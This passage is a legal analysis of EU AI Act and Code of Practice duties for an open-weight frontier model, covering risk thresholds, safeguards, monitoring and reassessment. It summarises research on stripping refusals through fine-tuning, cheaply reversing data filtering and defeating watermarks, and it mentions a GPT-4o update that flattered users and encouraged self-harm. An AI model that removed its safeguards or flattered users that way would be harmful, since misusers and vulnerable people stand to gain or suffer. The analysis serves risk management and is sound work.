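| Post-market monitoring under the Code | Stops on 1 March 2029 | Continues while a business offers the files | Stops when supply stops, even if people still run copies |
| Security measures under the Code | Stopped at the upload on 1 February 2027 | Same | Same |
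| Keeping existing records | Follows fixed periods | Same | Same |

The last reading best fits the Guidelines, on which the Commission will base its enforcement. One objection is that this reading creates a duty without end, because somebody may still run a copy in 2045. But expecting the same effort for such an old model as for a new one would be unreasonable, and the Commission doesn't ask for it, because it wants measures to be proportionate to the risk.

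The Code also reduces the work. Signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and they must update the Model Report every six months only for their most capable models on the market. For an old model with few users, the continuing duty might only involve keeping an address open for incident reports and testing again when new evidence warrants it. Planning for this continuing duty is probably the safest course for the company, although the Court of Justice could still prefer one of the shorter readings.

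The choice also affects how long the Commission has to impose a fine. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission has five years from the conduct, or from the day the conduct ends if it is continuing. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

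Suppose the company neglects its risk assessment throughout 2028 and stops it altogether when it deletes the page. If the duty ended on 1 March 2029, the five-year limit for a fine would expire in March 2034. An investigative step, such as a request for information, would restart the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting any time in court. If the duty instead lasts as long as the model is in use, the company is still in breach and the five years have not begun.

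### A model that better ones have overtaken

By March 2029, the example model may be far behind the best models available, and so no longer have the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class. But its provider may have no set procedure for asking to be released from the duties.

Under the European Commission's copy of Article 52, a provider may argue against classification "with its notification". The company had to notify in 2026, when its model was still in training and perhaps close to the frontier. The Guidelines confirm that the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". Only providers whose models the Commission designated under Article 52(4), on the Annex XIII criteria, may request a reassessment after six months under Article 52(5). This excludes models classified by compute and models the Commission designated because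 their providers failed to notify.

The presumption also won't lapse on its own, because a model's training compute never falls, but the Commission could raise the threshold by delegated act. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the example model, at 3 × 10^25, would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though the Commission could still find that it had them.

The company could still write to the Commission, with a fair argument that Article 51(1)(a) covers only models that still have high-impact capabilities. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to keep the list of models with systemic risk up to date, which would be odd if a model classified by compute could never leave it. Against this, lawmakers provided for later reassessment only for providers whose models the Commission designated, not for those whose models crossed the compute threshold. That omission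 looks more like an oversight than a policy, because it is hard to see why designated models should have the easier exit. But the company cannot treat itself as released from its duties while it waits for an answer.

If the Commission agreed, the company's Article 55 duties would end. The example model would also qualify for the open-source exemption, so the company would no longer have to keep the technical documentation current.

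This relative test suits hosted models better than published ones. An open-weight model can fall well behind the best hosted systems and still be the most capable model available without filters or account checks. Its abilities have not declined, and people who want to misuse it may prefer it to a stronger model that refuses them. The company would have to address this in any request to be released from the duties, because the Commission expects the boundary of the class to move as "risks evolve" as well as capabilities.

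### A model designated after release

In March 2027, a developer publishes a free and open-source model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer does not notify the Commission, and on the Commission's reading it does not need to. The model becomes very popular, and in November the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk under Article 52(4). The systemic-risk duties begin only then, so the developer has not broken them in the eight months before.

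But providers must do much of what these rules require before release, which is no longer possible for a model that is already out. Signatories of the Code must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. They must also approve their Framework, the standing document on how they manage systemic risk, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. Neither deadline works for a model that was released without needing a notification. A developer from outside the EU would also have to appoint its representative after release rather than before.

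Gaps in the documentation could be harder to fix. Until November, the open-source exemption meant the developer did not have to draw up technical documentation, including details of training and testing. It must now document a model it trained a year earlier, and may have since deleted the logs and lost the staff who worked on it. A developer whose model comes close to the frontier would benefit from keeping those records even while it is exempt.

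Deleting the hub page would not undo the designation. After six months, the developer could ask for a reassessment based on reasons that have arisen since the decision. A fall in the number of users might be such a reason. The deletion by itself would be a weak reason, because the model's capabilities would be unchanged and copies would still be in use.

### A provider that is sold or dissolved

The Act ties the duties to the provider, but Chapter V has no rule for what happens when a provider ceases to exist or sells its business. Those cases have to be resolved using the Act's definitions and company law.

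If an investor buys all the shares in the example company, it remains the same legal person and keeps its duties. In a merger, company law will normally pass them to the successor. An asset sale is more awkward, for example when a buyer takes over the weights, the trademark and the research team, and the old company carries on as a shell. Placing on the market means the *first* supply, which the old company made on 1 February 2027. On a literal reading, the shell is therefore still the provider, although it no longer has the people or records to carry out the duties, and the buyer does not become the provider merely by keeping the download page running. The parties can agree by contract that the buyer will carry out the duties, but this would not by itself release the seller from its duties to the Commission.

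If the company is dissolved without a successor, nobody is left to assess the model or report incidents, whichever reading of the lifecycle is correct. The Commission can't fine a company that no longer exists. For high-risk AI systems, Article 18(2) addresses part of this problem by requiring member states to arrange for the documentation to remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or stops operating. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. A provider from outside the EU will have left a copy of its documentation with its representative. That could help the authorities understand the model, but it wouldn't let them change the copies in circulation.

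### Models released before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives that date in an update written after the Digital Omnibus. According to the Guidelines, the provision covers these models throughout their lifecycle. If Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 405B again in 2026, the new version would therefore seem to share the older model's deadline.

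The official descriptions of the deadline differ slightly. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page (2025), the Act applies to these models "from 2 August 2027". Article 111(3), which prevails over the web page, requires providers to "take the necessary steps" to comply by that date, so a provider that starts its first risk assessment on 2 August 2027 is already late.

The European Commission does not require providers of these models to retrain them or make them unlearn material where that is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases in the copyright policy and the summary of training content. Because the disclosure goes in those two documents, the exemption seems to concern training data, and it is not a general excuse for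 leaving a dangerous model unchanged.

The Code also lets a signatory use a model from before the Code's publication in July 2025 as a "safe reference model" for comparison with newer ones, even if the old model has not gone through the full assessment. The signatory must know the old model well enough and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

If a provider's duties ended when it stopped supplying a model itself, Meta could delete its download pages for Llama 3 405B in July 2027 and never have any duties under Article 55 for that model, however many companies still ran it. This is a strong reason to reject that reading, because it would reward providers for withdrawing support from older models just before the rules began to apply to them.

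A provider of an older model has a more legitimate opportunity if it has not yet notified the Commission. It can send its arguments with the notification, and its model will be compared with the best models at the time of notification. That could be an easy case to make for a model from 2024. The company in the example does not have this opportunity because it had to notify during training.

### How long to keep the records

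Retention periods don't depend on when the model's lifecycle ends. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least ten years after they place the model on the market. The documentation includes detailed descriptions of the architecture, the evaluations, the safety mitigations and, as far as the signatory knows, how others have built the model into AI systems. For the example model, the minimum period runs to 1 February 2037, even if the company deletes the hub page in 2029.

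Later fine-tunes belong to the same model, so they don't restart the retention period for documentation. If the company uploads a new version in 2035, the rule as worded would require it to keep that version's documentation for only two more years. A careful provider would keep it longer, since the Commission may still ask about that version.

Records of serious incidents have a separate minimum retention period of five years, counted from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. If a copy of the example model contributes to a serious incident in May 2036 and the company documents it that month, it must keep the record until May 2041, four years after the period for the general documentation ends.

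These are commitments under the Code. The Act itself sets a ten-year retention period for representatives of non-EU providers, but Article 53 sets none for a provider's own files. An EU-based company that has not signed the Code must keep its documentation up to date and produce it on request, and how long that duty lasts again depends on when the model's lifecycle ends.

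## What has to be decided before the weights are published

A provider's records include its reasons for releasing the model. These reasons are unusually important for an open-weight model, because the upload is the last decision about it that the provider can fully control. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but sets no level at which a risk becomes too high. Under the Code, signatories set that level themselves, test the model against it, and release the model only if it passes.

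### The acceptance test

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, signatories divide a systemic risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories must always do this for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and large-scale manipulation. For other risks, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

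In its Framework, the signatory also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. If these include filters on its own servers, it cannot publish the weights of a model in that tier unless it has an equally effective safeguard that works without the servers.

The signatory must leave a safety margin below its limit, to allow for three kinds of error or change:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because users give it better tools;
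- the tests may have understated what the model can do;
- someone may circumvent or switch off the safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the release, or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

Suppose the company in the example uses a 100-point test of how well a model solves practical problems in a biology laboratory, and sets its limit at 60. The finished model scores 5 because it refuses most of the questions. When the company's staff remove the refusals and train the model further on biology, it scores 48. The Code requires evaluators to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and some of those people can fine-tune it. The company therefore has to use the score of 48 and decide whether a margin of 12 points is enough.

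The company also chose the limit of 60. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must decide in advance so that they can't adjust their tolerance when a release is due. In the example, the deadline for approving the Framework was no later than October 2026, more than three months before the upload. The company could still change the limit later, since the Code allows updates to the Framework. But it would have to record the reason and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, so raising the limit from 60 to 65 in January would be hard to explain.

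### Which safeguards go with the weights

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including pressure from fine-tuning attacks. Signatories must consider their release strategy when they judge robustness, so a safeguard that is adequate for a hosted model can be inadequate once the same model's weights are public. The measure lists eight kinds of safeguard, most of which change or disappear when the weights are published.

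| Safeguard in Measure 5.1 | Where it works | After other people download the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | In the weights | Every copy has it; undoing it takes further training on suitable data |
| Training the model to refuse or give unhelpful answers | In the weights | Every copy has it at first; fine-tuning removes it cheaply |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | On the provider's servers | Protects only the provider's own service |
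| Staged access | In the provider's release plan | Ends when the weights become public |
| Safety tools for other companies | On the systems of whoever installs them | Helps only those who choose to use them |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | In the analysis of a particular version | Would not automatically cover an altered copy |
| Identification and monitoring of AI agents | In networks and shared protocols | Depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the copy |
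| Emerging methods, such as making the model's reasoning easier to inspect | Varies | Depends on whether the method is part of the weights |

A company can publish a good filter alongside its weights, and the software firm in Lyon may well install it to protect its customers, but somebody who wants to misuse the model will leave it out. That person then faces only the safeguards in the first two rows, so the company's case for release depends heavily on how long those safeguards last.

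### How long trained safeguards last

Refusals are the weaker of the two. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b some further training, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods designed to resist such changes in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers often report that their methods withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best last only several hundred training steps. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

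Filtering is instead meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used all the data for one model and removed most of the text related to biological threats for the others. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A two-stage version, in which a small classifier reviewed documents that a keyword list had flagged, used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

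The researchers tested the models with biology questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter version of the test, where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. The researchers fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text and found them more than ten times as resistant as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly broke a leading safeguard of the other kind. An honest customer such as the firm in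 Lyon could therefore weaken some safeguards accidentally.

But a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models passages containing the answers, the models answered well. A second safeguard helped, but no defence withstood the passages combined with fine-tuning. The researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions and did not test whether a model could help anyone do harmful laboratory work.

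OpenAI had less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut this way, to stop refusing, and found that the two performed similarly in biology. The most likely explanation is that a model still learns most of a subject from half of a large body of text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it.

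*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides evidence both for and against filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that process protein sequences instead of text, and removed viral proteins from the training data of some of them. Filtering had more effect on larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it reduced the correlation between the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory measurements by 0.124 on average, and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

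The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral families they had removed, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing for this cost 47 to 79 dollars in the most expensive case. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under 100 dollars if the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

These sums are small partly because the models are small. Restoring the largest protein model took about 0.25% to 0.4% of its original training compute, by the 6 × P × D formula. In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the training data. The example model's computing cost about 34 million dollars, so undoing its filter would cost roughly 20,000 to 140,000 dollars if the same shares applied. That is a long extrapolation from much smaller models, but a criminal group or a small company could afford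 even the upper figure.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology questions and texts they used came from a collection that cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for whole areas of science and engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A developer that filtered out that knowledge could end up with a model that is poor at repairing software.

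The company in the example could reasonably claim that filtering prevents biological misuse by a novice with no machine-learning skills, but it could not claim this for anyone with a dataset and a modest budget. Under the Code, the more an acceptance decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory must test it, including under attack. For an open-weight model near the frontier, it is safer to make that decision on the assumption that the model's refusals have already been removed and that the effects of filtering may be undone too.

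### Testing the worst version before anyone else can make it

Wallace and colleagues did roughly this for gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

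In biology, the team trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist material. The model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge but did worse on the team's other three tests. On a set of tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search.

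The team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but this improved its cybersecurity performance very little. Every model they tried on simulated computer networks scored 0% unless it received hints.

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI published the weights but did not release the fine-tuned versions.

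The study is a good template for the Code's acceptance test because it tests the model an attacker could build. Its main weakness is that it gives only a lower bound on that model's capabilities. The team acknowledged that their training data were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped group might get more out of the model. OpenAI also judged its own release against its own threshold, although SecureBio took part in the testing. The Code generally requires independent external evaluations as well.

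Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported its own fine-tuning attacks before release. Without such a test, a signatory would struggle to complete its Model Report, which must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when evaluators have drawn out its full abilities. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, so the company in the example, whose training run ends in mid-November 2026, can complete them before February. But it would have little time to retrain the model if the results were bad.

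### Releasing in stages

A developer can learn more by offering hosted access before it publishes the weights. Measure 5.1 includes this approach among its examples, along with delaying the release of the parameters for download. If the company in the example opened its paid service in February as planned but waited until May to upload the weights, it would have three months of logs showing what customers try to do. Until then, it could also correct the model for everyone at once.

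Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

A hosted stage is most informative if customers can fine-tune the model, since many of them will do that with the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer at this stage would usually not restrict the training data customers submit, because it wants to see realistic misuse before it releases the weights. This is risky, and it only works if the developer monitors use closely. An attacker who expects the weights in May might also wait for them rather than misuse the hosted model.

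A developer can give people partial access to a model by keeping some of the network's layers on its own servers, tying the model to particular hardware, or encrypting it so that it only accepts inputs the developer has prepared. All three methods are immature. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the encryption methods currently handle models with tens of millions of parameters, at most about a thousandth the size of the example model.

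If the company sells hosted access in the EU in February, it places the model on the market then and needs its full risk assessment and Model Report by that date, even if it publishes the weights later. It would have to review the assessment before publishing the weights, because an assessment that relied on server-side filters would no longer hold. Releasing the model in stages gives the company better evidence for deciding whether to publish the weights, but publication is as hard to reverse as it would be without the earlier stages.

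### The argument for a larger margin

Copies of an open-weight model stay in use after its developer discovers a mistake, so the harm can continue for much longer than with a hosted model. A developer should therefore accept less risk of a mistake when publishing weights than when hosting a model.

By a rough calculation, the same mistake would do about 36 times as much harm in a published model as in a hosted one. This assumes that harm continues at a constant rate until the model goes out of use, which takes 30 days for a hosted model and three years for a published one. To keep the expected harm equal, a developer that accepts a 5% chance of exceeding its limit with a hosted model should accept only about 0.14% with a published one.

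Suppose the error in the company's score of 48 is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. Allowing a 5% chance of exceeding the limit requires a margin of about 8 points, and allowing a 0.14% chance requires about 15. Adding the smaller margin brings the score to 56, which passes. Adding the larger one brings it to 63, which is over the limit of 60, so the company could sell access to the model but would have to keep the weights private.

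The numbers are invented, and the rate may not be constant. Vaccines, software repairs and better screening may reduce the harm from an old model over time, while better tools and fine-tuning methods could increase it. The calculation also leaves out the lasting benefits of publication, such as independent research. Still, the margin grows only from 8 points to 15 while the harm grows 36-fold, so requiring more caution doesn't have to mean banning open release.

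The Code requires a margin that is appropriate to the risk and takes into account that people may switch off safeguards. It gives no figures and does not expressly require a larger margin for open weights. But it treats a risk as more serious if its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, and it refers to the precautionary principle where scientific evidence is incomplete. A signatory that used the same margin for open and closed releases would need a good explanation.

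### Counting only the added risk

Many open-weight developers would reply that only added risk should count. If people can already download a model that scores 47, publishing one that scores 48 adds almost no risk, whatever the limit is.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI say they looked more closely at added risk for gpt-oss than in earlier OpenAI releases because so little can be done after an open release. On most of the biology tests, they found that some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before its extra training. The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss because they did not fine-tune the other models, which would have raised those models' scores.

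The argument has some support in the Code, which describes the risk of weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". A model cannot lower a barrier that others have already removed. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and urge the Commission to apply it only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. That would exclude models well behind the frontier, but it would not settle whether a model at the frontier is safe to publish.

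Small additions accumulate. If each new open-weight model scores 3 points more than the last, five releases raise the best available model's score from 45 to 60, though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

Appendix 2 of the Code contains a more disciplined version of the argument. A signatory can treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, separately for each systemic risk, if

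- it foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise;
- its model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor ones that do not materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards or in what users can do with the model, that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must be safe enough. Unless it was released before the Code, its provider must have completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.

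These conditions exclude the most common added-risk argument, that somebody else has already published something comparable. A model released in 2026 without a full assessment cannot serve as a reference. If the reference is a competitor's model, the signatory also has to allow for what it can't learn from the public weights. A hosted reference model would rarely work for an open-weight release, because anyone with the weights can remove safeguards that the hosted model keeps.

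The gpt-oss results show how strict the benchmark condition could be. DeepSeek R1-0528, from May 2025, is old enough to be a reference without a full assessment. But the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on the SecureBio tests. OpenAI would have had to argue that the increase was minor and had no material effect on the risk, even though it had not fine-tuned the DeepSeek model for comparison.

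A signatory that meets the conditions for a risk is exempt from some duties, such as appointing independent evaluators for that risk. If it meets them for every risk, it can also skip the regular six-monthly update of the Model Report. Appendix 2 lets it use an existing model as evidence, but it still has to decide whether its own model's risks are within the acceptable limit.

It leaves some room for gradual drift. A model that passes by comparison, completes its assessment and has its report on file could apparently become the reference for the next, slightly stronger model. The tiers should eventually stop this, provided the signatory does not raise them.

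Timing is also a problem for open weights. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped. That delay is tolerable for a hosted model because the provider can restrict access in the meantime. But a publisher of open weights would finish its assessment long after the weights had spread. Publishers would be wiser to do the full assessment before the upload, even where the Code allows a shorter one.

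### Why the security commitment ends at the upload

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. They must guard at least against insiders and outside groups, including a team comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to a million euros to spend. The commitment ends when the weights become public or the signatory securely deletes them.

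Before the upload, security preserves the developer's ability to decide whether to publish the weights. If someone leaked them in December 2026, the model would in effect be published before the company finished testing it, with no chance to add safeguards or decide against release. Until the assessment is complete, a developer doesn't know whether it will be able to publish, so intending to publish doesn't justify saving money on security during those months.

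The Code's definition of "model" covers different versions as the context requires, so the sensible reading is that publishing one version does not end the commitment to protect the others. To find its worst-case score of 48, the company made a version with no refusals and extra training in biology, and those weights are not on the hub. On this reading, the company must keep protecting that version or delete it. The same applies to an improved version that it has trained but not yet released.

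The commitment also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public weights. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model. This is the simple form of the added-risk argument, because the Code's exemption does not depend on whether the public model is safe. That form is easier to defend for theft than for release, because security only prevents people from obtaining the weights, and they can already obtain a more capable model.

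Each strong open release widens the exemption. Once the company publishes the example model, signatories with weaker private models no longer have to protect them under the Code, although Article 55(1)(d) still requires adequate cybersecurity for any model with systemic risk. Publishing the model therefore affects other developers' precautions as well as the company's own, and deleting the hub page later would not restore the old level of protection while copies remained available elsewhere.

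## Monitoring and reassessing a model whose use cannot be logged

The company's case for publishing the example model rests on tests it finished before 1 February 2027. After the upload, other people will connect the model to new tools, train it further and find better ways to draw out its abilities, so some copies may become more dangerous than the version the company tested. The Code sets out a cycle of light evaluations, post-market monitoring and full reassessments to catch such changes. The company can test its own copy at any time, but monitoring is harder because it has no logs of what happens on other people's machines.

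### What sets off a reassessment

Light evaluations are quick tests, often automated, that don't have to meet the Code's full evaluation standard. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run them at trigger points, which they choose and justify in their Framework. A trigger point may be a date, a stage of training, or a change in who can use the model, which tools it has, or how much computing power it uses to answer (inference compute). If the light evaluations, the monitoring or reports of serious incidents reveal something worrying, the signatory must investigate further or repeat the full assessment.

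Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the Model Report, and redo the full assessment behind it, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that new facts have "materially undermined" their case for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- a condition has come about that the signatory's own Model Report named as one that would defeat its case;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (the tools, computing power and access it has) have changed materially;
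- people use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods or other developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

A signatory can work out in advance what test score would undo its case for release, as the first example shows. The model in that example scored 48 on the company's biology test, against a limit of 60. Suppose the company published it with the smaller margin of 8 points, which covers only measurement error. The score plus the margin is 56, which leaves 4 points for later improvement, so the case for release fails once a credible test puts the model above 52. If the company states that threshold in its Model Report in February, the AI Office can hold the company to it later.

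Trigger points are harder to choose for an open-weight model. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that follow the Code, written by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. It proposes light evaluations at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the developer gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. Almost all of these events happen inside the developer's company.

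The same is true of the list in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework recommends new tests after a material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or the form of release. After the upload, other people may change most of these even if the company in the example changes none.

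A Framework for an open-weight model therefore also needs triggers based on events outside the company. These could include a widely used new program for running AI agents, a cheaper method of removing safeguards, or a fine-tuned version that scores higher than the original on a public leaderboard. The Code allows such triggers because the kinds of trigger point it lists are only examples. Fixed dates are a useful backup because the company may not notice the other events.

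### Which monitoring methods reach downloaded copies

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information about their model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and effects while it is on the market. It lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account, but they don't have to use all of them.

| Method in Measure 3.5 | Where it works | Limits for the example model |
| --- | --- | --- |
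| Collecting feedback from end users | Mainly the provider's own service | The company can ask its customers, but users of copies have to volunteer |
| Reporting channels, including anonymous ones | Downloaded copies too | People must know which model was involved and where to write |
| Incident reporting forms | Downloaded copies too | The firm in Lyon knows which model it uses, but its customers may not |
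| Bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) | Downloaded copies too | Researchers can attack their own copies, but a repair reaches only those who update |
| Community evaluations and leaderboards | Downloaded copies too | They measure ability, not use |
| Regular talks with affected groups | Downloaded copies too | They bring out harms that people have noticed and connected with the model |
| Watching code repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Downloaded copies too | It finds only public traces |
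| Supporting independent research | Downloaded copies too | Researchers choose what to study |
| Logging and metadata analysis, with watermarks and similar techniques | Logging on the provider's own service only; watermarks partly on copies | Whoever runs a copy can switch off or damage many watermarks |
| Recording breaches of use restrictions | Depends on the licence | The permissive licence restricts very little, so this covers mainly the paid service |
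| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Not on downloaded copies | The Code's own example concerns models that the public cannot download |

Seven of the eleven methods work on downloaded copies, but each depends on somebody coming forward, publishing results or leaving public traces. Logging is the only method that records ordinary use as it happens, and it works only on the company's own servers.

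If a signatory offers AI systems built on its own model, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model there, which also gives it a sample of how people use the model. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted systems to infer how people misuse downloaded models, and a service that runs the same weights is about as comparable as a hosted system can be.

The logs from the company's paid service are a biased sample, though. Suppose the service has 50,000 customers and the company catches five of them seeking help with dangerous biology, or one in 10,000. If a million people run copies of the model, the same rate would give 100 such users. But people who want that help and expect the company to read its logs have a good reason to use a copy instead, so the number is probably higher. The logs are better evidence of the kinds of misuse people attempt than of how many people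 attempt it.

A provider can also ask people to identify themselves before they download the weights. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which deals with non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, points out that this can record who obtains a model but cannot control what they do with it. In the example, the licence allows downloaders to share the files, so the provider's records would also miss anyone who got them from someone else.

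### Tracing copies and their outputs

Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's outputs or weights, could let the company recognise outputs its model produces on other people's machines. Casper and colleagues explain that some methods add the pattern while the model is generating output, using software that the user can disable. Others train the pattern into the weights, so it travels with each copy. But evaluations suggest that common changes, such as fine-tuning, compressing or merging models, can make current output watermarks undetectable.

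The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a simpler technique, training a model to give its name and version when asked. This could help a hospital or a police force work out which model was involved in an incident. It would be less useful against someone who wants to hide the model's origin, since they could fine-tune it to give a different name.

Researchers can also compare two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues say that testing whether two models are independent takes little compute, but that charting all of Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also work poorly on models that combine several parents or were trained on another model's outputs. The company could test a suspected descendant it already had, but could not use the test to find one that somebody keeps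 private.

Few developers report any of this work. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods for safety in the documents for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, though developers may use methods they don't report. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that methods for monitoring a model after an open release are still underdeveloped. The Code defines "appropriate" measures partly by best practice and the state of the art, so a signatory can't yet be expected to trace every copy. But it would have trouble justifying ignoring public repositories and forums, which anyone can search.

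### What outside evaluators are still owed

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model after release, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. The access covers

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
- that version's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before an answer), if available;
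- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as one that its developer trained to help with any request, if it exists.

Measure 3.5 accepts a public download as a way to give access, "as appropriate". For the example model, the upload covers most of the first two items, because evaluators can download the weights, read the reasoning and test the model without asking permission. But if the company later offers a stronger version only through its paid service, evaluators will need access to that version too.

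The company should give selected evaluators secure access to the version without refusals that it made for its own tests and kept private. The Code calls for the version with the fewest mitigations. Evaluators could remove the refusals themselves, but they may damage the model's abilities in the process and would then underestimate the risk.

That version also has extra training in biology, which goes beyond removing a safeguard. The wording of Measure 3.5 doesn't clearly require the company to share this added ability, and sharing it more widely would increase the chance of a leak. If the company kept an earlier version with the refusals removed but without the biology training, sharing that version would fit the wording better. Measure 3.5 lets the company choose fewer evaluators and stricter security for the version it shares than for the public weights.

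Evaluators may be unable to run a model even if they can download its weights for free. The example model needs at least 200 gigabytes of memory just to load, or three chips with 80 gigabytes each, which a university group may not have. The Code doesn't specify whether a download is adequate for evaluators who can't run the model, but the company could solve the problem by giving them free use of its paid service or its hardware.

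The company must also publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, and it must not retaliate against those who test in good faith. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. For the example model, the delay gives other people time to prepare, but the old copies will still have the flaw when the findings come out.

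### The dates for the example model

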